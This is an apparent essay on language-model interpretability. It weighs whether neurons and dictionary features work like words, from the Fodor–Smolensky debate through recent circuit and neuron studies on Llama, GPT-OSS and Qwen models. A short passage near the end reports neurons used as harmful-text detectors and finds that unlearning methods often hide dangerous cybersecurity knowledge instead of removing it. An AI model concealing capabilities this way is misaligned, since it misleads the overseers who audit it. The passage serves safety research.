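Grindrod observes that SAEs fit atomism better than decomposition. An SAE fixes a number of directions, another model labels each one, and the result is a flat list that shows no relations between its entries. He doesn't endorse atomism, because the flatness comes from the method. He concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words, and that the network of similarities that gives words their meanings should have nodes for both. Templeton and colleagues had found that features with similar meanings lie close together, as words do.

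However, a network needs separate nodes, and directions form a continuum, with infinitely many between any two features. If all of these directions were features, we could not list the nodes to connect.

Grindrod answers from intuition that meaning seems at least partly discrete, even if the feature space isn't. In Templeton and colleagues' map of features, Helen Keller lies near Jane Goodall, but we don't expect another meaningful feature halfway between them, or one between salt and air conditioning. He makes an exception for words such as "tall", whose threshold depends on context.

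For people's names the intuition seems right. A text about both Keller and Goodall might well produce an activation halfway between their two directions, but the natural reading is "Keller and Goodall", which needs no new node. The intuition is less secure elsewhere. Between blue and green, for example, there is turquoise. The entry for "blue square" that large dictionaries can learn lies exactly halfway between "blue" and "square", and it is meaningful. The dispute over decomposition is about whether such an entry is a third unit or just two units at once, so intuition can't settle it without assuming an answer.

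I also doubt that features can join the network in the same way as words. Grindrod and his co-authors answered the instability objection by comparing a word's neighbours in two different spaces, which works because both spaces contain the same words. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same layer may share fewer than half their features. Comparing neighbours is much harder if the features differ from one training run to the next. Grindrod's conclusion still holds for words, but extending it to features requires a stable list of them, which nobody has yet produced.

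### The coffee in a cup of coffee

Much of this argument is older than SAEs. In the 1980s Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They argued that thought is systematic, so anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. The classical explanation is that thoughts are built like sentences, from symbols that can be rearranged. According to *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, this standard view requires complex symbols to have other symbols as literal parts, and their meanings to depend on the meanings and arrangement of those parts.

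Paul Smolensky replied that the attack worked only against networks with one unit for each concept. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he argued that a pattern over many units also has parts. He illustrated this with a method that Pylyshyn himself had suggested in a 1984 debate, which finds a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee.

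| Unit active for | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference represents coffee, but only coffee in a cup. Smolensky points out that we could equally have started with a can, a tree or a man. Coffee is usually a dry powder in a can and a berry on a tree, so each subtraction leaves a different pattern. The patterns have a family resemblance, and Smolensky thinks the network can use what they have in common much as a classical system uses an unchanging symbol. The division into parts is also only approximate, because "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to neither the coffee nor the cup.

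Smolensky says that a classical symbol has its context around it, while a connectionist symbol has its context inside it. The connectionist description fits "growing" rather well, since two of the four entries active in its representation seem to reflect the surrounding words.

The pattern for coffee fails separability, one of the six tests, because what counts as coffee depends on the rest of the state. The units in the table do better, since each stands for the same thing throughout. But Smolensky chose readable units to make the example easy to follow. In the networks he had in mind, units stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use, so single units would not correspond to words, and the pattern for a word would vary somewhat with context.

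Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected Smolensky's reply in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity: Why Smolensky's Solution doesn't Work*, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that it still failed. The word "coffee" appears in the phrase "cup with coffee", and it is the same word in "can with coffee". By the classical standard, a pattern that someone has to extract by subtraction, and that changes with its surroundings, is a much weaker sort of part.

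McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain why thought is systematic, their theory is inadequate, but if they explain it by building a language of thought out of units, they have only shown how to implement the classical theory, not offered an alternative to it. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, thinks that if part of the original attack were valid, it would establish something demonstrably false. He traces the mistake to underestimating the difference between distributed and localist representations.

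One can also call single units symbols without claiming that they resemble words. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) defines a symbol as an atom that is indivisible and distinct from other atoms, and that may or may not stand for something. Units qualify, with their activations attached as extra numerical information. A unit inside the network then designates only the process it carries out, which is to add up its inputs and transform the total. This definition doesn't help a reader, because a dictionary of such symbols would have nearly the same entry for every unit.

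### Symbols in the whole vector

Smolensky's 1987 paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, made a more precise proposal for how patterns can have parts, the tensor product representation. It addresses a weakness of any account that treats an activation as a plain sum of features. In such an account, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. CLIP's "success + grumpy" had the same problem.

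A tensor product representation gives one vector to each thing (a filler) and another to each position (a role). It binds them by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role, then adds up the results. Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Number 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
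| Cats as subject | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs as object | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: cats chase dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: dogs chase cats | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The two sentences now differ, and the network can recover who did what. Multiplying each pair of numbers by the subject role and adding the products gives the subject of the first sentence, doubled. The pair (1, 1) gives 2 and (1, −1) gives 0. Halving these gives (1, 0), which is "cats".

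For decades this was a proposal about how someone *could* design a network. In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that trained networks arrive at something close to it without anyone designing them that way. Smolensky is one of the co-authors. Their version adds a final step that mixes the numbers:

vector = W (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

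Here f is a filler, r is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, W is a table of weights, and b is a list of constants. After the mixing, no single number needs to have a meaning, although later layers can undo the mixing.

The researchers choose the fillers and roles, fit the equation to a network's own vectors, and then replace those vectors with the fitted ones. If the network still gives the right answers, the equation has captured the information the network uses. Their most thorough test used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, and replaced the vectors for the task's input across all 25 layers. With roles suited to each task, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points. A version that recorded which words were present but not their positions did worse on all six tasks.

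They also edited the vectors. To move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they subtracted the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and added the vector for "clever" as the object's adjective. The network then behaved as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Each edit changed every number in the vector by a precise amount. Across 31 types of edit, GPT-OSS responded as it would to the altered input about 90% of the time. Editing the vectors at a word's own position was nearly enough to replace the word but much less effective at moving it, so information about structure seems to be spread over several positions.

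McCoy and colleagues tested whether the network combines separate vectors for nouns and roles or has an unrelated feature for each combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". For eighty nouns in two roles, the first scheme needs 82 vectors and the second needs 160 features. They withheld some combinations when they fitted the equation. In most cases it still predicted the vectors for the missing combinations well enough to beat the best possible guessing, which it couldn't have done if each combination had an unrelated vector. Arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

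This is strong evidence that a network can contain symbols that are not units. It is weaker evidence about whether units can be words, because the researchers studied vectors whose individual axes have no special status, not the activations of MLP neurons. It also doesn't help to take "growing" apart, because the fillers are whole tokens such as "clever", chosen by the researchers. The method shows how a word is attached to its place in a sentence, but it doesn't break the word's own meaning into parts.

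The results also partly support both sides of the old dispute. The fillers work in roles they never occupied in the data used to fit the equation, and the edits show that the parts affect behaviour, which is close to what Fodor wanted from symbols. But McCoy and colleagues reject the conclusion that networks merely implement a symbol system. They favour what Smolensky calls limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems without quite reaching them.

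Their best evidence comes from a small network they trained to reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its full stop. For complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it was right 71% of the time with the model's real vectors and 96% with the tidied versions from the equation. The small network had apparently learned to rely on a symbolic structure that the real vectors only approximate. The 90% success rate for edits is weaker support, because some of the failures may come from an imperfect equation rather than the network.

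The equation gives each filler one vector wherever it appears, but the sentences contained words like "doctor" and "lawyer", which mean much the same throughout. Nobody has checked whether "coffee" keeps a single filler vector when it appears with a cup, a can or a tree.

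## Llama 3.1 8B: reading neurons by what they do

A list of the dictionary entries active on "growing" describes the word but doesn't show how the model uses those entries. In GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons mostly failed to identify the ones that affected the model's answers. Two studies from 2026 instead look first for neurons that change the output and then ask what those neurons mean. Both use Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in all.

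### Choosing between "is" and "are"

Arora and colleagues started with subject-verb agreement, a task simple enough to score exactly. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should give "does" a higher probability than "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The benchmark has four sentence patterns and pairs each sentence with a near-copy that needs the verb in the other number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each pattern, the researchers used 300 pairs to find the neurons involved and 40 other pairs to test them.

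Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The researchers' measure, m, is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They collect the neurons that seem to matter into a circuit, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Then they switch groups of neurons off by fixing them at their average activations, and compute m for the whole model, for the circuit alone, for everything except the circuit, and with everything off. Two scores follow:

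faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_off) / (m_model − m_off)

completeness = (m_rest − m_off) / (m_model − m_off)

Suppose m is 4 for the whole model, 0.5 with everything off, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.6 for the rest. Faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5, or 0.94, and completeness is 0.1 / 3.5, or 0.03. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

The second score, completeness, detects redundancy. If two separate groups of neurons can each determine the verb alone, a circuit containing only one group has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But when that group is removed, the other still determines the verb, so completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit is missing half of the mechanism.

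Testing every possible circuit is out of the question, so the researchers estimate each neuron's importance and keep the highest scorers:

importance = (activation on the sentence − activation on its near-copy) × slope

The slope is how fast m changes as the neuron's activation changes. It varies between the two activations because the model is nonlinear. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points in between, ten in this study. Arora and colleagues also tried a newer method, RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers. If a neuron's gate sum is 3, Swish multiplies it by about 0.95, and RelP holds that 0.95 constant. RelP needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten, and it picked better circuits in almost every comparison. The researchers used the model with fixed multipliers only to choose neurons and ran the final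 tests on the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The choice between MLP activations and MLP outputs mattered even more than the choice of attribution method. With integrated gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs, which mix all of a layer's neurons together. Under that method, sparse autoencoders still did somewhat better than neurons, but RelP removed the difference.

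That undermines one reason for replacing neurons with learned dictionaries, at least for tracing circuits. The SAEs even had some advantage, because their circuits could include the error term, the unlabeled part of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild. But these SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. An SAE trained on the MLP activations themselves would be a closer comparison.

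None of this shows that the 200 neurons are readable, because the scores would be the same if each one responded to a jumble of unrelated inputs. The circuit also needs far more connections than neurons. When the researchers started with the 1,000 most important neurons and removed connections between them, their best method had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

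Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons in a circuit mean anything with a question that Anthropic researchers had studied in 2025, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The Anthropic team traced these steps with cross-layer transcoders, trained dictionaries that replace a model's MLP layers. Arora and colleagues used only the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

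They had no near-copy of the question this time, so they measured each neuron's importance against zero activation, and its effect on the sum of the five highest logits. They kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum, after excluding 12 neurons by hand. That left 257. (At 0.5% or more each, the 257 come to over 100%, which is possible because an early neuron's effect passes through later neurons and counts again there.)

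The researchers hand-picked 23 of the 257 because their automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups matching those of the Anthropic study. The researchers then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Notes on the descriptions | Top answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
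| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | One for English text, one multilingual, one for Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | One for statehood, one with a broader sense | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | One mainly Houston, one for various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | All mention "capital" | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | One for words ending in "un" | Yes |

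The changes mostly matched the labels. For example, with the Texas group suppressed, the model still answered with a state capital, but of another state. This is unlikely to be an accident, because damaging a random part of the model might well cause a wrong answer, but there is no reason to expect that answer to be a state capital.

Some of the labels fit badly, though. Neither neuron in the Dallas group has a description about Dallas. The descriptions may be wrong, or the model may recognise Dallas partly through a neuron that responds more strongly to Houston, in which case that neuron's real subject could be big cities in Texas. Either way, the name "Dallas" came from the question, and somebody who had only the descriptions and the activations would have read the group as "Houston, Texas". Running the same circuit on questions about Houston and El Paso would show whether the two neurons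 distinguish between cities.

The description of the "un" neuron covers what activates it, while the name of its group, "say Austin", covers what it does to the output. Both can be right, but a dictionary that listed only what activates each neuron would not help a reader predict the answer.

The hand selection also limits what the six groups prove. They contain 9% of the neurons that passed the threshold, chosen partly because their descriptions made sense, by people who knew which groups the earlier study had found. The other 234 neurons also contribute, and it is unclear whether they hold readable steps, general machinery for answering questions, or things that nobody can name. The faithfulness score could partly answer this by measuring how much of the preference for "Austin" survives when the 23 are kept and the other neurons are fixed at their averages. Steering random groups of two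 to six neurons from the remaining 234 would show how often an arbitrary group can change the answer. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

L23/N8079 (layer 23, neuron 8079) has a negative activation on the Texas question, and its description for negative activations is the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals. The researchers tested this neuron more widely by multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same kind. In a majority of them, adjusting this neuron alone made the state overtake the capital as the top answer, so that the model preferred "Texas" to "Austin", for example.

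This result goes further than anything in the GPT-2 XL study, where changing one neuron was never enough. It also fits a model that first works out the state and then, partly through this neuron, the capital. If the model had only memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions about Dallas, there would be no reason for "Texas" to be the next most likely answer.

This test is easier to interpret than the steering of the six groups because its multipliers never go below zero. A negative multiplier reverses the sign of a gated neuron's activation, so steering a group with −4 could change the answer either by removing the group's usual contribution or by adding the opposite one.

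All 50 questions are about state capitals, so "say a capital" might be too broad a name for the neuron. Asking for the capital of the country containing Lyon, or the largest city in the state containing Dallas, would show whether the neuron handles capitals in general, only US state capitals, or any question whose answer is a city in a place the model has just inferred.

### Reading an output as a list of words

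The names "say a capital" and "say Austin" are guesses about what neurons contribute, based on circuits and steering. We can also read a neuron's contribution directly, because an MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, w_out, to the residual stream, whatever activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this fact to reconsider the objections that led researchers to move away from neurons. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it on 23 November 2026.

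The simplest reading uses the model's own last step. To score a token t, the model takes the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector u_t that belongs to that token. A researcher can do the same with a neuron's output weights:

score(t) = u_t · w_out

When its activation is positive, a neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Reading a neuron this way is called the logit lens. If w_out is (0.6, −0.8) and the vector for "John" is (−0.5, 1), the score is −0.3 − 0.8 = −1.1. A positive activation therefore makes "John" less likely, but an activation of −3 adds −3 × −1.1 = 3.3 to its logit. With gated neurons, then, a researcher has to know whether the activation is positive or negative to tell which tokens the neuron promotes.

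Some lists are easy to read. Near the end of a small Llama model, one neuron's output lines up best with "coming", "Coming" and "Up", and another's with "det", "Det" and "DET". Other lists look like noise, such as "hazi", "unders" and "Lak". Clear lists are more common in later layers, as we'd expect from a method that assumes nothing happens between the neuron and the final scores. A vector written in layer 10 still passes through more than 20 layers, which may turn it into something else.

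The J-lens tries to correct for those layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the technique at Anthropic to find the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". Elie, in *J-space, open models*, a set of informal experiments run mostly by an AI agent, gives a plain account of the calculation. Nudge the residual stream at one layer while the model reads some text, and record how the final layer moves in response. Averaging the response over many positions and prompts gives a table of numbers, J, which turns a change at that layer into the typical change at the end. Applied to a neuron, the reading becomes:

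score(t) = u_t · (J w_out)

Suppose a neuron writes (1, 0) and the vector for "Austin" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives a score of zero. But if nudging that layer by (1, 0) usually moves the final layer by (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives a score of 0.9, so the neuron does promote "Austin".

The averaging is a weakness here. J describes what a nudge does in typical text, but a neuron acts only in the texts that activate it. If a neuron matters only in computer code, the average might hide its effect there. The lens also returns tokens for neurons that do something other than promote words, such as helping the model keep track of an open bracket or directing attention in a later layer. A list of promoted words will miss or misdescribe these roles. Liu and Deng found that only about a quarter of SAE entries in two Gemma models favoured a clear group of tokens. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026),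 a survey of the many variants, loosely defines a lens as something that takes activations and gives a "somewhat human-interpretable, maybe causally relevant output". Because the output may not be causally relevant, Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off, or moved their outputs to other layers, to test what they had read.

### John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel

Their best example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat model. It adds "John" when the prompt is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. The automatic description, which comes from the same set that Arora and colleagues used, covers only what activates the neuron and doesn't mention John.

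The neuron looks polysemantic from its triggers alone, since hacking tools and evangelists have nothing obvious in common. But its output favors one word, "John", and both triggers make sense if the neuron is active when "John" is about to come next. Similarly, the activations of Cammarata's Titanic neuron looked unrelated until somebody checked which word followed.

But "adds John" could describe only spelling. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "John wrote a Gospel" uses the name to talk about a man, while "John has four letters" only mentions it. A neuron that pushes towards the same four letters for a man and a computer program seems closer to mentioning the name than using it, and its output is a homonym, like "bank".

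French text can help test whether the neuron stands for a string of letters or a name, because the evangelist is called Jean in French but the program is still called John the Ripper. If the neuron stands for the letters, it should be active before the program's name and inactive before the evangelist's. If it is also active before "Jean" and promotes it, then it tracks a name that people recognise across languages. English also has useful test cases, such as "Johnson" and "john", the slang word for a toilet, which share the letters but not the name.

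The description could also be too broad, as GPT-4's descriptions often were. The two prompts don't show that the neuron is active before John Lennon or John Deere. If it isn't, other neurons must supply "John" in those cases, and "adds John" correctly describes the neuron's effect but doesn't reliably predict when it will occur. Goodfire's researchers would study what drives the neuron in each case and group its uses into modes, as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls them.

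Even if the neuron only handles spelling, that may be because it is late in the network, and may not be true of neurons in general. Layer 28 is close to the end, where the model has to choose a particular token, and the "say Austin" neurons are in layers 30 and 31. The same explanation probably doesn't fit the Texas neuron in layer 6, because the model was not about to output "Texas". Late neurons may be words in the literal sense that they promote a particular word, while earlier ones stand for things.

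For someone reading the model's state, the John neuron is about as informative as the printed word. It shows that the model is leaning towards "John" but not which John, so the reader has to look at what else is active.

### How often a neuron adds two things

A worse failure would be a neuron that promoted "John" and "pineapple" together. Each time the Gospel activated it, "pineapple" would become more likely unless the rest of the model cancelled the effect. The toy model of superposition predicts outputs like this. In the pentagon, unit 1 has positive weights on three of the five features, so any activity in that unit counts towards all three.

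Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence against heavy mixing of concepts in what neurons write, but it is weaker evidence against faint mixing, because a neuron could slightly affect thousands of irrelevant tokens and still have one concept that stands out.

The result also answers a narrower question than the one people asked about the cat-and-car neuron. They objected that a neuron could respond to unrelated things, and the John neuron does that without counting towards the 1%. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so its effects are guaranteed some consistency. But the vector may still promote unrelated words, and someone has to decide when two words are unrelated.

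In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) decompose neurons of the same model. They observe that neurons with one clear concept tend to promote a few tokens strongly and have little effect on the rest. They measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the token scores' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. If one of ten tokens scores 9 and the other nine score −1, the mean is 0, the variance is 9 and the kurtosis is 657 / 81, or about 8.1. If five tokens score 3 and five score −3, the mean and variance are the same but the kurtosis is 1.

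Their method, ROTATE, searches for directions that stay close to a neuron's weight vector but have higher kurtosis. After finding one, it masks the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times for each vector. They call these directions vocabulary channels. For 100 random neurons in each of two layers, they had a language model describe each channel of the gate weights, write texts that did and didn't match the description, and check whether the matching texts activated the neuron more.

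| Source of the descriptions | Channels that passed, layer 18 | Channels that passed, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% | 58% |
| Closest entries of an SAE | 49% | 46% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% |

Removing one channel from a neuron's weights switched off its response to the matching texts without affecting its other responses. In head-to-head comparisons, descriptions that combined all of a neuron's channels won two to three times as often as earlier kinds, including the kind used to label the Texas circuit. Some of the odd labels in that circuit may therefore come from the describer rather than the neurons.

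Like the John neuron, this shows that one neuron can have several separate triggers on the input side. On the output side, the two studies seem to conflict, because Avrahamy and colleagues also split output weights into channels, and in their view most neurons entangle several concepts. But the number of channels depends on how many times the search runs, much as the number of SAE entries depends on the researcher. Splitting also generally raises kurtosis, even when the tokens are related. When a few tokens stand out equally from a vocabulary of 128,000, kurtosis is roughly 128,000 divided by their number, so going from two prominent tokens to one doubles it, whether the two are "John" and "pineapple" or "king" and "queen". A neuron can therefore have many output channels that all belong to one topic, and the 1% could still be right. To compare the studies properly, someone would have to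 take neurons that ROTATE splits and judge, without seeing which came from where, how many of the output channels are unrelated and matter in the same sentence.

### The same output in different layers

Lists of the words each neuron promotes are more useful if they mean the same thing at layer 10 as at layer 25. Earlier work gave reason to doubt that they do, since representations appeared to change from layer to layer. If each layer used its own code, a reader would need a separate dictionary for each of the model's 32 layers.

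Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is plausible because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until something cancels it. Later layers therefore have to use old contributions alongside new ones, which is easier if the layers share a code.

The finding concerns only what neurons output, so two neurons with the same output may respond to different things. It is also qualified by "roughly" and "most", so a word list could mislead in some layers.

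### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap found that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. This supports part of the remaining objection, that facts seem to have no location. If hundreds of neurons hold the knowledge that Austin is the capital of Texas, reading one of them doesn't reveal it. But the neurons involved in a fact generally represented concepts related to it, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts distributed but readable.

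That seems at odds with the neuron in Arora and colleagues' study that could change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Texas" on its own. The two experiments probably disturbed different things. "Texas" was the right state, so the model had still linked Dallas to Texas, and nothing suggests that it had lost the fact that Austin is the capital. It skipped the step from the state to its capital. A step that every question about capitals needs can depend heavily on one neuron, while a single fact can draw on neurons for Texas, for cities, for government and for Austin itself.

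A code like that resembles Jakobson and Halle's features for phonemes, each of which is clear although none identifies a phoneme by itself. It differs from the code that Baeumel and colleagues suspected in BERT, where a word might need 250 neurons that mean nothing individually. But "related" is a loose standard, because a neuron for Texas is related to thousands of facts. Someone who saw it active along with neurons for cities and government might guess Austin or Houston's mayor. Readable neurons narrow down what the model is using but don't always identify the specific fact.

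### Neurons as detectors

In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons read this way are useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that most activate each neuron, its automatic description and its J-lens reading. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods.

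The John neuron shows why choosing neurons by output alone would be risky. Someone who wants to detect text about password cracking might choose it for its output, but it would then flag the New Testament, because detection depends on what activates a neuron. A neuron's output matters for steering.

The way facts are spread across neurons affects unlearning, which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap studied models that had supposedly unlearned material from a cybersecurity benchmark, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If a fact rests on many neurons that also serve other facts, it is hard to erase, and training can lower the test score more easily by adding something that blocks the answer. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model helped the researchers see how the methods lowered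 the scores.

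## Qwen3-32B and the claim that most neurons have one main job

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seldom adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once, although topics as different as hacking and the Gospels can trigger it. Five weeks before they published, Cammarata had made a broader claim about Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He thinks people can already say what almost every neuron in it is for.

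He counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately. From what he calls preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. They don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

### What counts as one job

The 90%, like the 70% for GPT-2 XL, depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Researchers often set the cut-off at a percentile, but a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation can give a very different result. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 20 on one token in 10,000 and stays below 0.5 on all the others. The top 1% contains 100 tokens, 99 of which barely activate the neuron, so someone who reads them all will probably report no clear pattern. A cut-off at half the maximum keeps only the token with an activation of 20.

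An observer must then decide, for example, whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one job or two. The share also varies with the neuron's depth in the network.

The neuron that grew from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" has one main job and an offshoot if nearly all its strong activations come from text containing "iy". If "do it yourself" accounts for a third of them, an observer could just as well count it among the 7% with two related jobs. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself", and not "diy", might call it an arbitrary mixture.

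In smaller sets that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons (the 90% plus the 7%) are not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker requirement than having one meaning, because a neuron with two related jobs meets it but still needs two definitions.

Cammarata doesn't want a standard cut-off for all neurons, and he included an overall figure partly because early reviewers felt lost without one. Working without a standard cut-off is reasonable when exploring a network, but it makes the 90% figure hard for another team to reproduce.

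A neuron can also have one main job that no single English word describes. thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, and compares such neurons to German compound words. Cammarata says that neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common his team has found. People can learn such a specific category, but its description has many parts that could be wrong, and only tests on new text can show which parts must be present for the neuron to activate.

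### How many neurons a token needs

Goodfire's technical paper of 10 November relies less on this kind of judgement. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the paper doesn't test the 90% figure directly. The layers of this mixture-of-experts model contain many small MLPs called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one shared expert processes every token.

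The researchers first tested whether the many weak activations matter. In each layer, for each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, this would be a rise to about 2.06, which typically means giving the correct token about 6% less probability.

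Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But average loss can rise only slightly even when particular abilities are damaged. The researchers restored the model's reasoning with what they call double-negative activations. These occur when two negative sums in a gated neuron multiply to give a positive activation, which is usually weak because the gate is nearly closed. So some weak activations seem to matter more than one would expect from the average loss.

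In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai, a group outside Goodfire, points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%.

The group then ran the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose.

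| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If neurons are words, reading everything that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for one token means reading 286,000 words, about as many as in three novels. Answering a narrower question can take far fewer. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain a choice between "is" and "are". But a complete reading gets longer as models grow, even if every word is clear.

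The group also doubts that expert neurons are as selective as they look. In two mixture-of-experts models, a neuron's strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router had sent to its expert. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models thus comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the objection may not apply there.

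### Modes and dictionary senses

A neuron's strong activations could still come from a jumble of inputs. Most earlier studies dealt with this by asking whether the texts that activate a neuron have something in common. Tigges and colleagues treat that as a secondary question, because the answer depends on what the observer accepts as one concept. They ask what the neuron does in the computation instead:

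1. They take a case in which the neuron is strongly active and trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. The result is a subcircuit.
2. They do the same for many other cases.
3. They cluster the subcircuits by similarity, and call each cluster a mode.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with a much larger causal effect than the others. The rest had a few modes that the researchers could describe.

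A lexicographer does something similar when she sorts quotations containing a word into piles and writes a numbered sense for each pile. Neurons with one dominant mode are like words with one common sense and some rare ones. But a lexicographer sorts by what the speakers meant, while the modes depend on which parts of the network are active. A dictionary of first names would have no reason to separate John the password cracker from John the evangelist, but the John neuron in Llama would probably have two modes, because different neurons are likely to detect each one.

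A neuron's meanings can also differ in fewer ways than a word's. "Bank" can mean the side of a river in one sentence and a lender in another. A neuron's modes all add the same vector to the residual stream, apart from its size and sign, so they can differ only in what activates the neuron and how later layers use its output. Tigges and colleagues trace in two case studies how the model tells a neuron's different meanings apart. When the model needs other neurons to do this, a reader has to look at them too, and the neuron fails the test of separability as "bank" does.

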